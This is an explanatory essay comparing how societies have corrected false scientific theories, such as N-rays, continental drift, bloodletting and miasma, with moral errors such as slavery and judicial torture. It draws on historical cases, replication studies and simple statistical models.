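# How societies have corrected scientific errors and moral errors

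## What does it mean to compare scientific error with moral error?

People have given up false theories about the world, and they have also given up practices that nearly everyone now condemns. Comparing the two means asking which kind of error societies correct faster and more reliably, and what leads them to correct each kind.

In 1903 the French physicist Prosper-René Blondlot described a new form of radiation, N-rays, and other physicists at first confirmed it. The evidence was a faint visual effect, which observers went on "seeing" after someone had secretly disconnected the part of the apparatus that supposedly caused it. The rays did not exist. Judicial torture is an example of a practice that European courts abandoned. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), quotes the historian Cicely Veronica Wedgwood, who wrote that courts in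 central Europe tortured people at most criminal trials around the time of the Thirty Years War (1618 to 1648). Torture can produce a false confession, which is a kind of empirical failure, but the wrong that people now see in it was done to the suspect, and the judge did not suffer from it.

The claim examined here is that scientific and moral errors differ in kind. On this view, anyone who acts on a false belief about nature runs into failed predictions and failed projects, but a person can act on a bad value for life and prosper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, applies this claim to AI systems in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The N-ray affair complicates the claim about scientific error, because physicists thought they saw an effect that did not exist until somebody arranged a test that it could fail.

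### Terms and measures

An empirical error is a false belief about how the world works. A moral error is a practice or view that people now widely judge wrong, whether or not moral truths exist independently of people. A community self-corrects when it abandons its own error through its own procedures or conflicts. Corrective pressure is a harm, loss or signal that an error produces and that reaches the people able to change it. For example, a tortured suspect's pain becomes corrective pressure only when it reaches someone who can change the procedure.

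When a society corrected a moral error depends on whether we mean its opinions or its conduct, because either can change before the other. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until the US federal government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill use this episode in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) to show how outward conformity can turn into real belief. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes changes in the opposite order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he argues that people widely thought the British slave trade and Chinese footbinding immoral long before either ended, and that collective shame and honour finally moved people to act.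 Factory farming seems only partly corrected, since many people in Western societies find it hard to justify but most of them still buy its products.

The comparison also depends on whose opinions are compared. Blondlot's colleagues could reject N-rays without consulting the public. Slavery involved owners, traders, legislators and the buyers of what enslaved people produced, and no body of moral specialists had the authority to settle the question for them. Comparing how quickly physicists change their minds with how quickly a nation does would unfairly favour science. It is fairer to compare specialists with specialists, such as physicists with moral philosophers, and the public with the public.

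Four measures make the historical cases comparable:

- Delay is the time from the first strong objection to general abandonment.
- The cost of an error may fall on the people who hold it, on others, or on both. An engineer with a false theory of bridges may lose his own bridge; a slave owner with a false view of slavery exports nearly all the damage.
- The signal has to travel from the place where the damage happens to the people who can act on it. It may go through an experiment, a death count, a petition, a revolt or a fall in profits, and each of these can be blocked at a different point.
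- People may convert, or other people may replace them. When a population's average opinion shifts because older people die and younger ones think differently, demographers speak of cohort replacement, and the shift is then no evidence that anyone was open to argument.

How quickly a society corrects an error is a separate question from whether people changed their minds or were replaced. A quick change can come entirely from replacement, if a new government dismisses the old officials, and a slow one can come from people who really changed their minds.

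### When does the clock start?

Delay looks like the most objective of the four measures, and it is the easiest to bend. Slavery shows how far.

Aristotle defends slavery in the *Politics*, which House Divided, a history project at Dickinson College, dates to 350 BCE. He also reports objections to it that he thought worth answering. Some opponents, he writes, hold that the distinction between slave and free exists only by law and is "contrary to nature", and therefore unjust (Benjamin Jowett's translation, 1999 edition). He adds that many jurists detest the notion that greater strength entitles one man to enslave another, and that philosophers disagree about it.

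A stronger candidate is a sermon by Gregory of Nyssa, a Christian bishop of the fourth century CE. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, explain that the sermon starts from the premises that human beings share one nature, that this nature is free, and that God gave them dominion over non-rational creatures and not over each other. Gregory reminds his audience that master and slave breathe the same air and become the same dust. According to *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2009), no other surviving text from antiquity condemns slavery so fiercely. But the sermon does not directly call for legal abolition. Huffmaster (2019) points out that Gregory does not even clearly order his listeners to free their own slaves, and that scholars often cite the historian Susanna Elm for the finding that he owned slaves himself.

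The delay is much shorter when counted from the start of organised campaigning. British opponents of the slave trade formed a national campaign in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade 20 years later, in 1807. Counted to the same ban, the delay is over 1,400 years from Gregory's sermon and more than 2,150 years from Aristotle's unnamed critics. The length also depends on the end date chosen. The 1807 ban covered buying and shipping enslaved people, but Parliament left their legal ownership in place in the colonies until an act of 1833, 46 years after the campaign began.

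The right figure depends on the question. The long figures measure how long a good argument can go without effect, and the short ones measure how fast a political system responds once people organise to press it. Even the long figures probably start too late, since enslaved people knew something was wrong without hearing it from a philosopher, and few of them left writings. Dating scientific errors is difficult for the same reason. Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the earth goes round the sun in the third century BCE, some 1,800 years before Copernicus published the idea in 1543. If we measure science from Copernicus and morality from Aristotle's critics, science will look quick and morality slow, mostly because of the dates we chose. A fair comparison has to start from the same kind of event in both, either a recorded objection or an organised challenge.

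### Measuring the past against the present

A more basic problem than dates is that calling slavery an error that people corrected assumes the later view is better, and the people making that judgement hold the later view.

*Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses two invented characters to illustrate the difficulty of recognizing moral progress. Obert believes in moral progress and cites democracy, free speech and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that a random walk will also look like inevitable progress if you measure progress only by difference from your own current state.

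The arithmetic behind Subhan's reply is short. Picture a society's values as a point with *n* coordinates, one for each moral question, and let each coordinate move in every period by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance *s*². If *T* is the present and *t* some earlier time, the expected squared distance between the values of that time and today's is

$$E\,|x_T - x_t|^2 = n\,s^2\,(T - t).$$

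The typical distance between past values and today's falls steadily to zero as *t* approaches the present, even though nothing in the random walk pulls values towards today's. This distance grows with the square root of elapsed time, so the society of 400 periods ago looks about twice as wrong as the society of 100 periods ago. An observer at any other date would draw the same reassuring curve, falling to zero at their own date.

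Yudkowsky does not think we can answer this objection by admitting that we are morally imperfect. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine descendants who condemn our treatment of them. But someone could be misreading past changes and projecting that misreading onto the future. He asks for evidence that moral change has a direction, and for an account of how people who lack a moral ideal come to have it. Defining progress as democracy, for instance, does not explain how the first democrats arrived at the idea.

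The version in the Forethought essay does not depend on randomness. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that whatever processes led to modern Western values also produced the people who now admire those values. They write that it is "trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values". This would be true even if history had followed strict laws, and people with a different history could say the same of their own values. It is also compatible with several explanations of why values have converged. This version seems harder for a defender of progress to answer, because showing that moral change was not random would not show that it was good.

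The usual reply is to state the standard before looking at the history. The Blog of the APA separates the question of what the criteria for moral progress are from the question of whether any changes have met them. Moral progress then means a change in moral beliefs or practices that is an improvement by a stated standard, even if things are still bad. If the standard is harm, we can ask whether criminal procedure inflicts less suffering on suspects than it did in 1630, and the answer is the same whenever the question is asked. If the standard is consent, slavery fails it in Aristotle's Athens just as it does in a colony in 1807.

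The best evidence that this reply is not a trick is that applying a stated standard can lead to conclusions its holder dislikes. Moorhouse and MacAskill try out total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The American fertility rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it had never done so, the United States would now have over a billion people, so by this standard the fall may have been an enormous loss. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. They call all such cases disputable, but a standard that can be used to identify decline measures more than distance from the present.

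The reasoning can become circular again when somebody chooses the standard, and modern people tend to choose harm and consent. The philosopher Dale Jamieson starts instead from cases that any plausible standard must count as progress, such as the abolition of slavery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concedes that his list may reflect the bias of his own liberal culture. Others look for values that many cultures share. The Blog of the APA cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who found wide agreement on caring for family, reciprocity, fairness in dividing resources and respect for property. This agreement is of limited help, because slave owners constantly appealed to property. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's approach seems more promising for history. He provisionally treats a situation as a moral problem when the people in it resent it, and he looks for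 solutions that everyone affected would accept if they were fully informed and sympathetic to one another. The complaint then comes from people living at the time. Aristotle's critics and Gregory are useful for the same reason, because they show that the case against slavery was available to their contemporaries, though picking out the ancient writers who agree with us is also selective.

We can at least test whether moral change is random. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested taking moral judgements that changed long ago and counting how often they later flipped, since a random walk should flip more often than a process with a direction, even a noisy one. The changes have to be old because recent ones may not have had time to reverse. Few reversals would answer Subhan, but not the argument from Moorhouse and MacAskill, because a process can move steadily in the wrong direction.

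### Do moral truths have to exist?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks; anti-realists think none are. A realist can see the end of slavery as a discovery, somewhat like a discovery in physics. Pragmatists such as Kitcher see morality as a social tool and progress as solving problems better, which is "progress from" a bad situation with no fixed destination. Discovering moral truths and developing moral ideas are not always easy to separate. Thomas Nagel, a realist, holds that reasoning could always have revealed what was wrong with slavery, but that the case for religious freedom was out of reach for anyone living under feudalism. Anti-realists can also talk about progress. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) notes that they typically accept that the appearance of progress challenges their view and try to explain it in other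 ways, for instance by non-moral standards. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky denies that morality is objective but still counts the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress. By progress he means a change he endorses, for reasons such as better knowledge or better reasoning, and not whatever opinion comes next.

Most of the historical questions can be answered without deciding between these views. A realist and an anti-realist can read the same account books to see whether slavery was profitable, and the same petitions and votes to see what reached Parliament and who changed sides. They can debate whether abolition was contingent, meaning that it depended on particular people and events and that history could plausibly have gone otherwise. They can also ask whether societies that kept a practice now judged wrong grew weaker for it, which is the part of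 the opening claim that historical evidence can best test. Archives cannot show whether the change brought anyone closer to a moral truth. The history still matters to a realist, because if the pressures that ended slavery had nothing to do with its wrongness, abolition was still right, but there is less reason to expect the next moral change to be right.

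## How quickly have scientists dropped false theories?

The end of a false theory is usually easier to date than the end of a moral error. In the table, the first date is when someone published evidence that the theory could not easily explain, and the second is when most specialists had stopped defending it. Both dates are judgements, and another historian could move several of the older ones by a decade.

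| False theory | First strong contrary evidence | General abandonment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phlogiston (burning things give off a special substance) | 1772: metals gain weight when they burn | about 1800 | about 28 years |
| Caloric (heat is a fluid) | 1798: boring a cannon yields heat without apparent limit | about 1850 | about 52 years |
| N-rays | 1903: other laboratories cannot see them | 1905 | about 2 years |
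| Fixed continents | 1912: Wegener's first lecture on drift | 1967 | 55 years |
| Polywater (water has a second, thicker form) | 1970: the samples contain impurities | 1973 | 3 years |
| Stress as the main cause of stomach ulcers | 1984: most ulcer patients carry a bacterium | 1994 | 10 years |
| Cold fusion (nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature) | spring 1989: other laboratories cannot repeat it | end of 1989 | under a year |

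How quickly scientists dropped a false theory depended little on their field. Physicists took half a century to give up caloric and about two years to give up N-rays.

### Fifty-five years for the continents

In January 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Others had suggested this before him, but he collected far more evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together. Fossils of Mesosaurus, a small freshwater reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, are found only in southern Africa and South America. Mountain belts and rock layers stop at one shore of the Atlantic and resume on the other. Ancient glaciers left scratches of about the same age in South America, Africa, India and Australia, including places that now lie in the tropics.

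Most geologists rejected Wegener's idea that continents move. Many explained the matching fossils on separate continents by land bridges that had since sunk into the sea. This explanation was weak, because continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and should not sink into it. Geologists had a much better objection to Wegener's mechanism. He suggested that forces from the earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Although Wegener was right that continents move, he also relied on surveys that had Greenland moving by metres a year, hundreds of times too fast. Geologists had no agreed way to weigh matching fossils against a physicist's calculation, and the argument was still unresolved when Wegener died in 1930.

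Magnetic evidence settled the question. When lava cools, its iron-bearing minerals record the direction of the earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s British physicists used old rocks to trace where the magnetic north pole had been at different times, and rocks from Europe and North America gave two different paths. The earth has only one north magnetic pole, so the difference made no sense unless the continents had moved. Closing the Atlantic on the map brought the paths roughly together. Many geologists distrusted the readings because the rocks' magnetism was so faint. In 1955 a ship towing a magnetometer off the west coast of the United States recorded long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism in the sea floor, which nobody could explain.

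Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge University offered an explanation in 1963. They started from a proposal by the American geologist Harry Hess that molten rock rises at ridges in the middle of the oceans, hardens, and moves away on both sides. If the earth's field reverses from time to time, each new strip of sea floor records the direction of the field at the time it hardened. The width *w* of a stripe on one side of the ridge is then

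$$w = v\,\Delta t,$$

where *v* is the speed at which the floor moves away from the ridge and Δ*t* is the time between two reversals. At 4.5 centimetres a year, an interval of 700,000 years leaves a stripe 31.5 kilometres wide. Two predictions follow. The pattern on one side of a ridge should mirror the pattern on the other, and the widths should match the dates of reversals that other researchers were working out from lava on land.

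Hardly anyone took much notice of the idea at first, partly because many geologists doubted that Earth's magnetic field had ever reversed. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of Columbia University published magnetic readings that the research ship *Eltanin* had taken across a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes on the two sides of the ridge were almost perfect mirror images, and their widths matched the dates of reversals recorded in rocks on land. By 1967 most geologists accepted that continents move.

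Geologists accepted continental drift 55 years after Wegener's lecture but only four years after Vine and Matthews's prediction. Four years is too short for a generation of geologists to die, so most of the shift in the 1960s must have come from people changing their minds. The old view did almost no practical harm, so people outside geology had no reason to press for an answer. The evidence had to come from instruments at sea, and the US Navy paid for much of that work for its own purposes.

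### One visitor to Nancy

Scientists dropped N-rays, which Blondlot announced in 1903, much more quickly. He claimed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he located its lines by watching a faintly glowing thread brighten in a dark room. British and German physicists could not see the effect. In September 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy and secretly removed the prism in the dark, which did not affect the readings. Wood published his account that month, and within about a year almost nobody outside Nancy was still working on N-rays. The French Academy of Sciences still gave Blondlot a prize in December 1904, largely for earlier work, and he never accepted that he had been wrong.

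Scientists took a little longer to drop polywater because they had so little of it to test. Soviet chemists reported in the 1960s that water condensed in hair-thin quartz tubes froze at a lower temperature and boiled at a higher one than ordinary water. In 1970 Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories in the United States, showed that the infrared spectrum of polywater looked much like that of his own sweat. Boris Deryagin, polywater's leading Soviet supporter, conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

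Scientists seem to have dropped false theories faster mainly when there was a simple test that anyone could repeat. Robert Wood was able to test the claim for N-rays during a short visit to René Blondlot's laboratory. Testing continental drift required magnetometers that ships could tow and a dated record of magnetic reversals, neither of which existed when Alfred Wegener proposed the theory in 1912. It also helped when scientists agreed on what would count as evidence. They agreed that the N-ray spectrum should disappear when the prism was removed, but had no agreed standard for how many shared fossils would prove that two continents had once touched.

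Correction can also be slower when people have a large stake in the answer. Ulcers are a plausible example. After the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium in 1984, ten years passed before a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics. Drug companies were earning a great deal from acid-reducing pills that patients took for years, though many doctors also sincerely believed that no bacterium could live in stomach acid. Cold fusion is a counterexample. It promised almost free energy, and the state of Utah put up millions of dollars, but the claim collapsed within months because hundreds of laboratories could try the experiment. Seven cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that such stakes delay correction most when a claim is slow or expensive to test.

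### Half the findings fail to repeat

Most scientific claims are single findings reported in one paper, not broad theories like continental drift, and few are checked by a visiting scientist like Wood. Over the past decade, researchers have begun to repeat such findings in large numbers.

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, described repeating 100 studies from three psychology journals. The group used bigger samples and the original materials where it could get them. Statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. The effects in the repeats were half as large on average.

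That result is now eleven years old, and a much broader study has since been published. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and 291 co-authors tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. Reviewers checked each plan in advance, and the typical repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. For about 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, which means the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation between people, down from about 6% in the original studies.

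A failed repeat does not prove that the original claim was false. Tyner and colleagues used thirteen definitions of success and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. They had chosen only positive results, some of which were bound to shrink because chance overestimates are more likely to reach statistical significance. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a verdict. When he pooled each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original, he could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, but the pooled estimates were much closer to the repeat's result than to the original's. Many of these effects are probably real but much smaller than first reported.

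The problem also affects biomedicine. In Brazil, 56 laboratories repeated biomedical experiments that used three common methods, including a standard test of anxiety in rodents. eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* reports success rates between 15% and 45%, depending on which of five preset criteria one uses. The original effects were typically 60% larger than those found in the repeats, according to *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*.

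### When patients bear the cost

Doctors who use a treatment that does not work rarely suffer for it themselves, and they often cannot see that it fails. To find out, someone has to run a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance and compares the results. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 such trials from 2003 to 2017. They found 396 medical reversals, cases in which a trial showed an established practice to be no better than an older or lesser one.

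The reversals make up 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed in this sense. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%. One reversal concerned tight stockings, which national guidelines recommended for stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the leg. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. A doctor on a ward could not have noticed that difference or judged that it was not meaningful. The wearers also had more adverse events (5% against 1%).

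Researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, so the 24% isn't an estimate of how much of medicine is wrong. The share also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a 2021 follow-up on leading cancer journals, counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or about 13%.

Scientists can also keep supporting a claim for years after its refutation is published. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, followed two famous 1993 studies which suggested that vitamin E cut the risk of heart disease by about 40%. In 2000 a large randomised trial found no benefit. Of the papers they sampled that cited the 1993 studies, 77% favoured vitamin E in 1997, 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005. Support for the claim that beta-carotene protects against cancer was even more persistent.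 Trials had contradicted that claim by 1996, and two of them had found more lung cancer among people who took beta-carotene, but ten years later 62.5% of the papers citing the main article for the claim were still favourable.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because authors who still believe a claim are the most likely to cite the paper that made it. Citations of the vitamin E studies also fell sharply, to 20% of their peak by 2006, while other articles from the same journal and year still received 55% of their 1997 level. Much of the correction came from people no longer mentioning the subject. The remaining believers wrote mostly in specialist journals, and those who defended beta-carotene did not discuss the trials against it.

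### Does science correct itself?

John Ioannidis, a co-author of the vitamin E study, describes six possibilities in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012). A published finding may be true or false, and a later attempt to repeat it may be right, wrong or missing. Science corrects itself in only one of these cases, when a finding is false and a later study shows that it is. Ioannidis guessed that this happened to at most 1% of findings in psychology, and that more than half were false and nobody had tried to repeat them.

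The estimate rests on arithmetic by the psychologists Harold Pashler and Christine Harris. If psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and a typical study detects a true effect 35% of the time, they will confirm 35 true ideas. If 5% of the 900 false ideas pass by luck, they will also "confirm" 45 false ones, so 45 of 80 published findings, or 56%, are wrong. Nobody knows whether one in ten tested ideas is true, and Ioannidis allowed that untested errors might make up anything from 30% to 95% of findings in different parts of psychology. Still, the model predicts that about 45% of findings would replicate in a study with high statistical power, close to the 49% that Tyner's team found in 2026. The match is only suggestive, because real effects that had shrunk would also fail to replicate.

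He argued that the tests were missing because nobody gains from running them. Only about 1% of the papers published since 1900 in the 100 most-cited psychology journals were replications. Fewer than a fifth of those repeated the original method directly, and about half involved at least one of the original authors. He also argued that flying aeroplanes and faster computers don't prove that science is working, because the number of correct results can grow every year while their share falls.

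Brian Nosek, a leader of the 2015 psychology project, took a more hopeful view of the same sort of evidence. According to The Psychologist, he told reporters that the project was an example of self-correction, since the researchers had volunteered their time for little individual credit. He has a point, and some of the obstacles have shrunk since. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, found the final dataset fully available for about three quarters of the articles they checked from 2024 and 2025. Those articles came from one leading journal, while the earlier papers came from dozens of mixed ones, and only 28.4% of the newer articles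 were fully reproducible from the raw data. Still, this looks like real improvement.

The two views can be reconciled, because scientists can correct themselves when somebody organises and pays for the test. The 2026 project needed 865 researchers and money from the US Defense Department's research agency to retest findings from 164 of the 3,900 papers it had sampled, about 4%.

### The errors nobody has caught

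All seven delays in the table come from errors that scientists eventually noticed. A false theory that everyone still believes has no date of abandonment, so the table can't include it. Leaving out such theories makes correction look faster and more certain than it is.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the bias. Suppose a false theory has the same small chance of falling in every year after the first strong evidence against it, so that such theories last μ years on average. If we look back at theories first contradicted *T* years ago and average only the delays *D* of those that have already fallen, we get

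$$E[D \mid D < T] = \mu - \frac{T}{e^{T/\mu} - 1}.$$

If the true average delay is 100 years and we look back 75 years, only about 53% of the false theories have been dropped, after an average delay of 33 years. A historian who counted only those would conclude that science drops false theories three times as fast as it does. The model also leaves out errors that nobody has yet found evidence against.

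The 2026 project partly avoided this problem by sampling published claims at random, before anyone knew which were wrong. However, its teams could try to repeat only the studies they had the money and skill for, and if a whole field shares a mistaken assumption, the repeat will contain the same mistake. Lists of past moral errors have the same bias, since slavery and judicial torture are on them only because people came to condemn them. But nobody has found a way to sample a society's moral views at random and put each one to a test that everyone accepts.

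## Why did bloodletting and miasma theory survive so many deaths?

Geologists took 55 years to accept that continents move, but their mistake hurt almost nobody. Doctors bled sick people for well over 2,000 years, and some of those patients died of it. Even patients with the power to stop the practice could not tell that it was harming them. King Charles II of England lost about 24 ounces of blood (some 700 millilitres) to his doctors before he died in 1685. George Washington, who asked to be bled, lost more than three and a half litres in the hours before his death in 1799.

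### Four humours and bad air

Greek physicians around 400 BCE taught that the body contains four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. They believed that people were healthy when the humours were in balance and sick when they had too much or too little of one. A doctor who found a surplus was therefore supposed to remove it by making the patient vomit, purging the bowels or opening a vein. A feverish patient's heat, red face and pounding pulse looked like signs of too much blood. Greenstone (2010), in *The history of bloodletting*, explains that bloodletting gained importance when Galen, a Greek physician of the second century CE, declared blood the dominant humour.

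Galen also believed that the body makes blood and uses it up, and that stale blood could therefore collect in the limbs. In 1628 the English physician William Harvey showed that blood circulates. This removed one of the reasons for bleeding, but doctors kept doing it, and by the early nineteenth century they had new reasons. François Broussais, a Paris physician, taught that every fever came from an inflamed organ, and he put leeches on the skin above it. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

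The end of bloodletting is hard to date because doctors stopped doing it long before they stopped recommending it. Warner (1980), in *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy*, shows that Edinburgh physicians bled fewer patients from the early 1830s and rarely bled anyone by the mid-1850s. Yet bloodletting was still described as suitable for pneumonia in a famous textbook in 1942 (Thomas, 2014). The first strong objection came around 1643, when the Flemish physician Joan Baptista van Helmont challenged his traditional colleagues to divide fever patients into two groups by casting lots, and to bleed and purge only one of them. *The ‘bloody Moloch’* notes that some regard this as the first proposal for a randomised trial, but nobody took up the challenge. Bloodletting became rare in Edinburgh a little over 210 years later.

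Miasma theory held that epidemics came from a poisonous vapour, or miasma, which rotting matter gave off and people breathed in. The idea is about as old as the humours, and most European doctors gave it up only in the 1880s and 1890s. It fit much of what people observed. Epidemics were worst in crowded districts that stank, and people who lived near marshes caught fevers (the word malaria comes from the Italian for "bad air"). Cholera, which reached Britain in 1831, crossed quarantine lines, and the doctors and nurses who touched the patients usually stayed well. Both facts counted against the rival view that cholera passed from person to person.

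The theory even produced good predictions. William Farr, the statistician who compiled England's death records, reasoned that if miasma was thickest by the river, cholera should thin out with height. In London's epidemic of 1849 it did. If *e* is a district's height above the Thames in feet, the deaths *D* per 10,000 inhabitants come very close to

$$D = \frac{2262}{e + 13}.$$

Farr's formula gives 98 cholera deaths at an elevation of 10 feet, 36 at 50 feet and 22 at 90 feet. His records for districts at about those heights show 102, 34 and 22. But the low districts also tended to drink the dirtiest water, and a false theory can predict very well when its supposed cause rises and falls with the true one.

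### Why doctors learned so little from deaths

In July 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after an opponent stabbed him through the chest. Over the following weeks his doctors took about 170 ounces of blood (4.8 litres), besides what the leeches drew. He recovered, and his physician wrote that the bleeding had saved his life.

Most sick people get better whatever anyone does. They also tend to call a doctor when they feel worst, so improvement often follows the visit. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, a survey study, describes how people today want to continue a treatment after feeling somewhat better, even when nothing shows that it helped. The Edinburgh epidemics that began in 1817 and 1826 must have encouraged the same mistake. They were largely relapsing fever, which killed only a small share of those who caught it and whose attacks usually end by themselves within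 about a week. Doctors bled these patients until they fainted. As Warner describes, the pulse slowed, the temperature fell, and the patient grew calm and slept. These effects were real and visible to any doctor, but they were poor evidence that the patient was more likely to live.

A moderately harmful treatment is also very hard to detect by experience. Suppose that 20% of untreated patients and 25% of bled patients die. Bleeding then kills one in every 20 people who undergo it. The number of patients *n* that a trial needs in each group is roughly

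$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}090,$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A doctor who saw 50 such cases a year would need more than 43 years, and would have to leave half his patients unbled throughout. In any one year he would expect about six deaths among 25 bled patients and five among 25 others. In roughly two years out of five, the bled group would have no more deaths than the other, purely by luck.

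Ordinary doctors tended to bleed their sickest patients most, rather than dividing patients evenly between treatments, so if more of the bled patients died, the severity of their illness seemed to explain it. The bias could also run the other way. When typhus broke out in Edinburgh in 1831, patients fainted after losing two or three ounces of blood, and doctors turned to supportive treatments such as alcohol. A doctor who bled all but his weakest patients would see many deaths among the unbled, and might conclude that bleeding protected people.

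Doctors excused the remaining deaths by saying that they had come too late or taken too little blood. In the early 1850s William Alison, the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, argued that inflammatory diseases had changed since the 1830s from a strong type, which called for bleeding, to a weak type, in which patients could not bear it. When homeopaths treated pneumonia without bleeding and had surprising success, Alison took this as evidence that pneumonia had changed. Other doctors thought that the human body had weakened, and blamed tobacco, tea and coffee, or town life. Alison's younger colleague John Hughes Bennett argued more simply that more patients survived because doctors bled fewer of them. Most leading physicians in this debate had begun their careers when bleeding was in fashion, and admitting the error would have damaged their profession's standing. They changed their practice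 during their careers but continued to defend the principle of bleeding.

### Only the survivors talk

Patients also spread a treatment's reputation, and those who do well may talk more. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews with clinical trials. About six months into the Atkins diet, 93% of reviewers reported losing at least 10 kilograms, compared with 27% of the participants in a trial. The trial participants also met with a dietitian, so they should have done better than readers of the diet book. Fake reviews could produce such a gap, but paid fakes would probably come in bursts, and the gap was similar in every period from 1996 to 2012.

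If every treatment gained equally from this bias, the best would still have the best name. de Barra and colleagues proved that this need not happen. Let *d*(*x*) describe how common each outcome *x* is, and let *f*(*x*) be the chance that a patient with that outcome tells others. The average outcome that other people hear about is then

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\int x\,d(x)\,f(x)\,dx}{\int d(x)\,f(x)\,dx}.$$

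*f* is zero for the dead. Imagine 100 patients under mild care, of whom 60 recover fully, 30 stay weak and 10 die. Of another 100 who are heavily bled, 60 recover fully, 10 stay weak and 30 die. Bleeding has cured nobody and has killed 20 people who would otherwise have survived in poor health. But 86% of the survivors who were bled are in full health, compared with 67% of the survivors of mild care, so a newcomer who asks survivors for advice will choose the doctor who bleeds.

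The theorem shows that for any treatment there could be a worse one with a better reputation. Bloodletting may have gained its reputation this way. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since bloodletting was most dangerous to people who were already frail. The argument is weaker for a village doctor, who knew which of his patients had died.

It also doesn't explain why anyone thought of bleeding the sick. The fame of Hippocrates and Galen can't be the whole reason, because Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, found the practice in many unrelated cultures, which used it in different ways and for different complaints. In their experiments, Americans retold stories from person to person along a chain. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies, and in one experiment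 a story about an accidental cut turned into a story about bloodletting. Miton and colleagues conclude that something common to human minds makes the cure attractive. Many cultures do speak of "bad blood" that has to come out. But people can remember a story about a treatment without trusting the treatment, and the American participants may well have heard of bloodletting before.

### Counting the bled

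An army surgeon may have had decisive evidence against bloodletting as early as 1816. That year, Alexander Lesassier Hamilton ended his Edinburgh thesis on camp fever with an account of 366 sick soldiers in the Peninsular War. Three surgeons took the patients in rotation, about 122 each, and tried to give them all the same care and comforts. Hamilton and one colleague never bled anyone and lost four and two men, respectively. The third surgeon used bloodletting and lost 35, or about 29%.

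Historians disagree about whether this trial happened. In the James Lind Library's *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting*, Iain Milne and Iain Chalmers acknowledge that Hamilton's very detailed diaries never mention the trial, and that his biographer, Lisa Rosner, calls it "almost certainly a fabrication". They see no strong reason to doubt him, because he kept careful records and his superiors praised his hospital work. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because if bleeding really multiplied deaths more than tenfold, army surgeons should have noticed without a trial. True or not, the account changed nothing. It appeared at the very end of a Latin thesis and came to light only after an archivist catalogued a trunk of Hamilton's papers in 1987. A solicitor had left the trunk with the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh in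 the 1830s.

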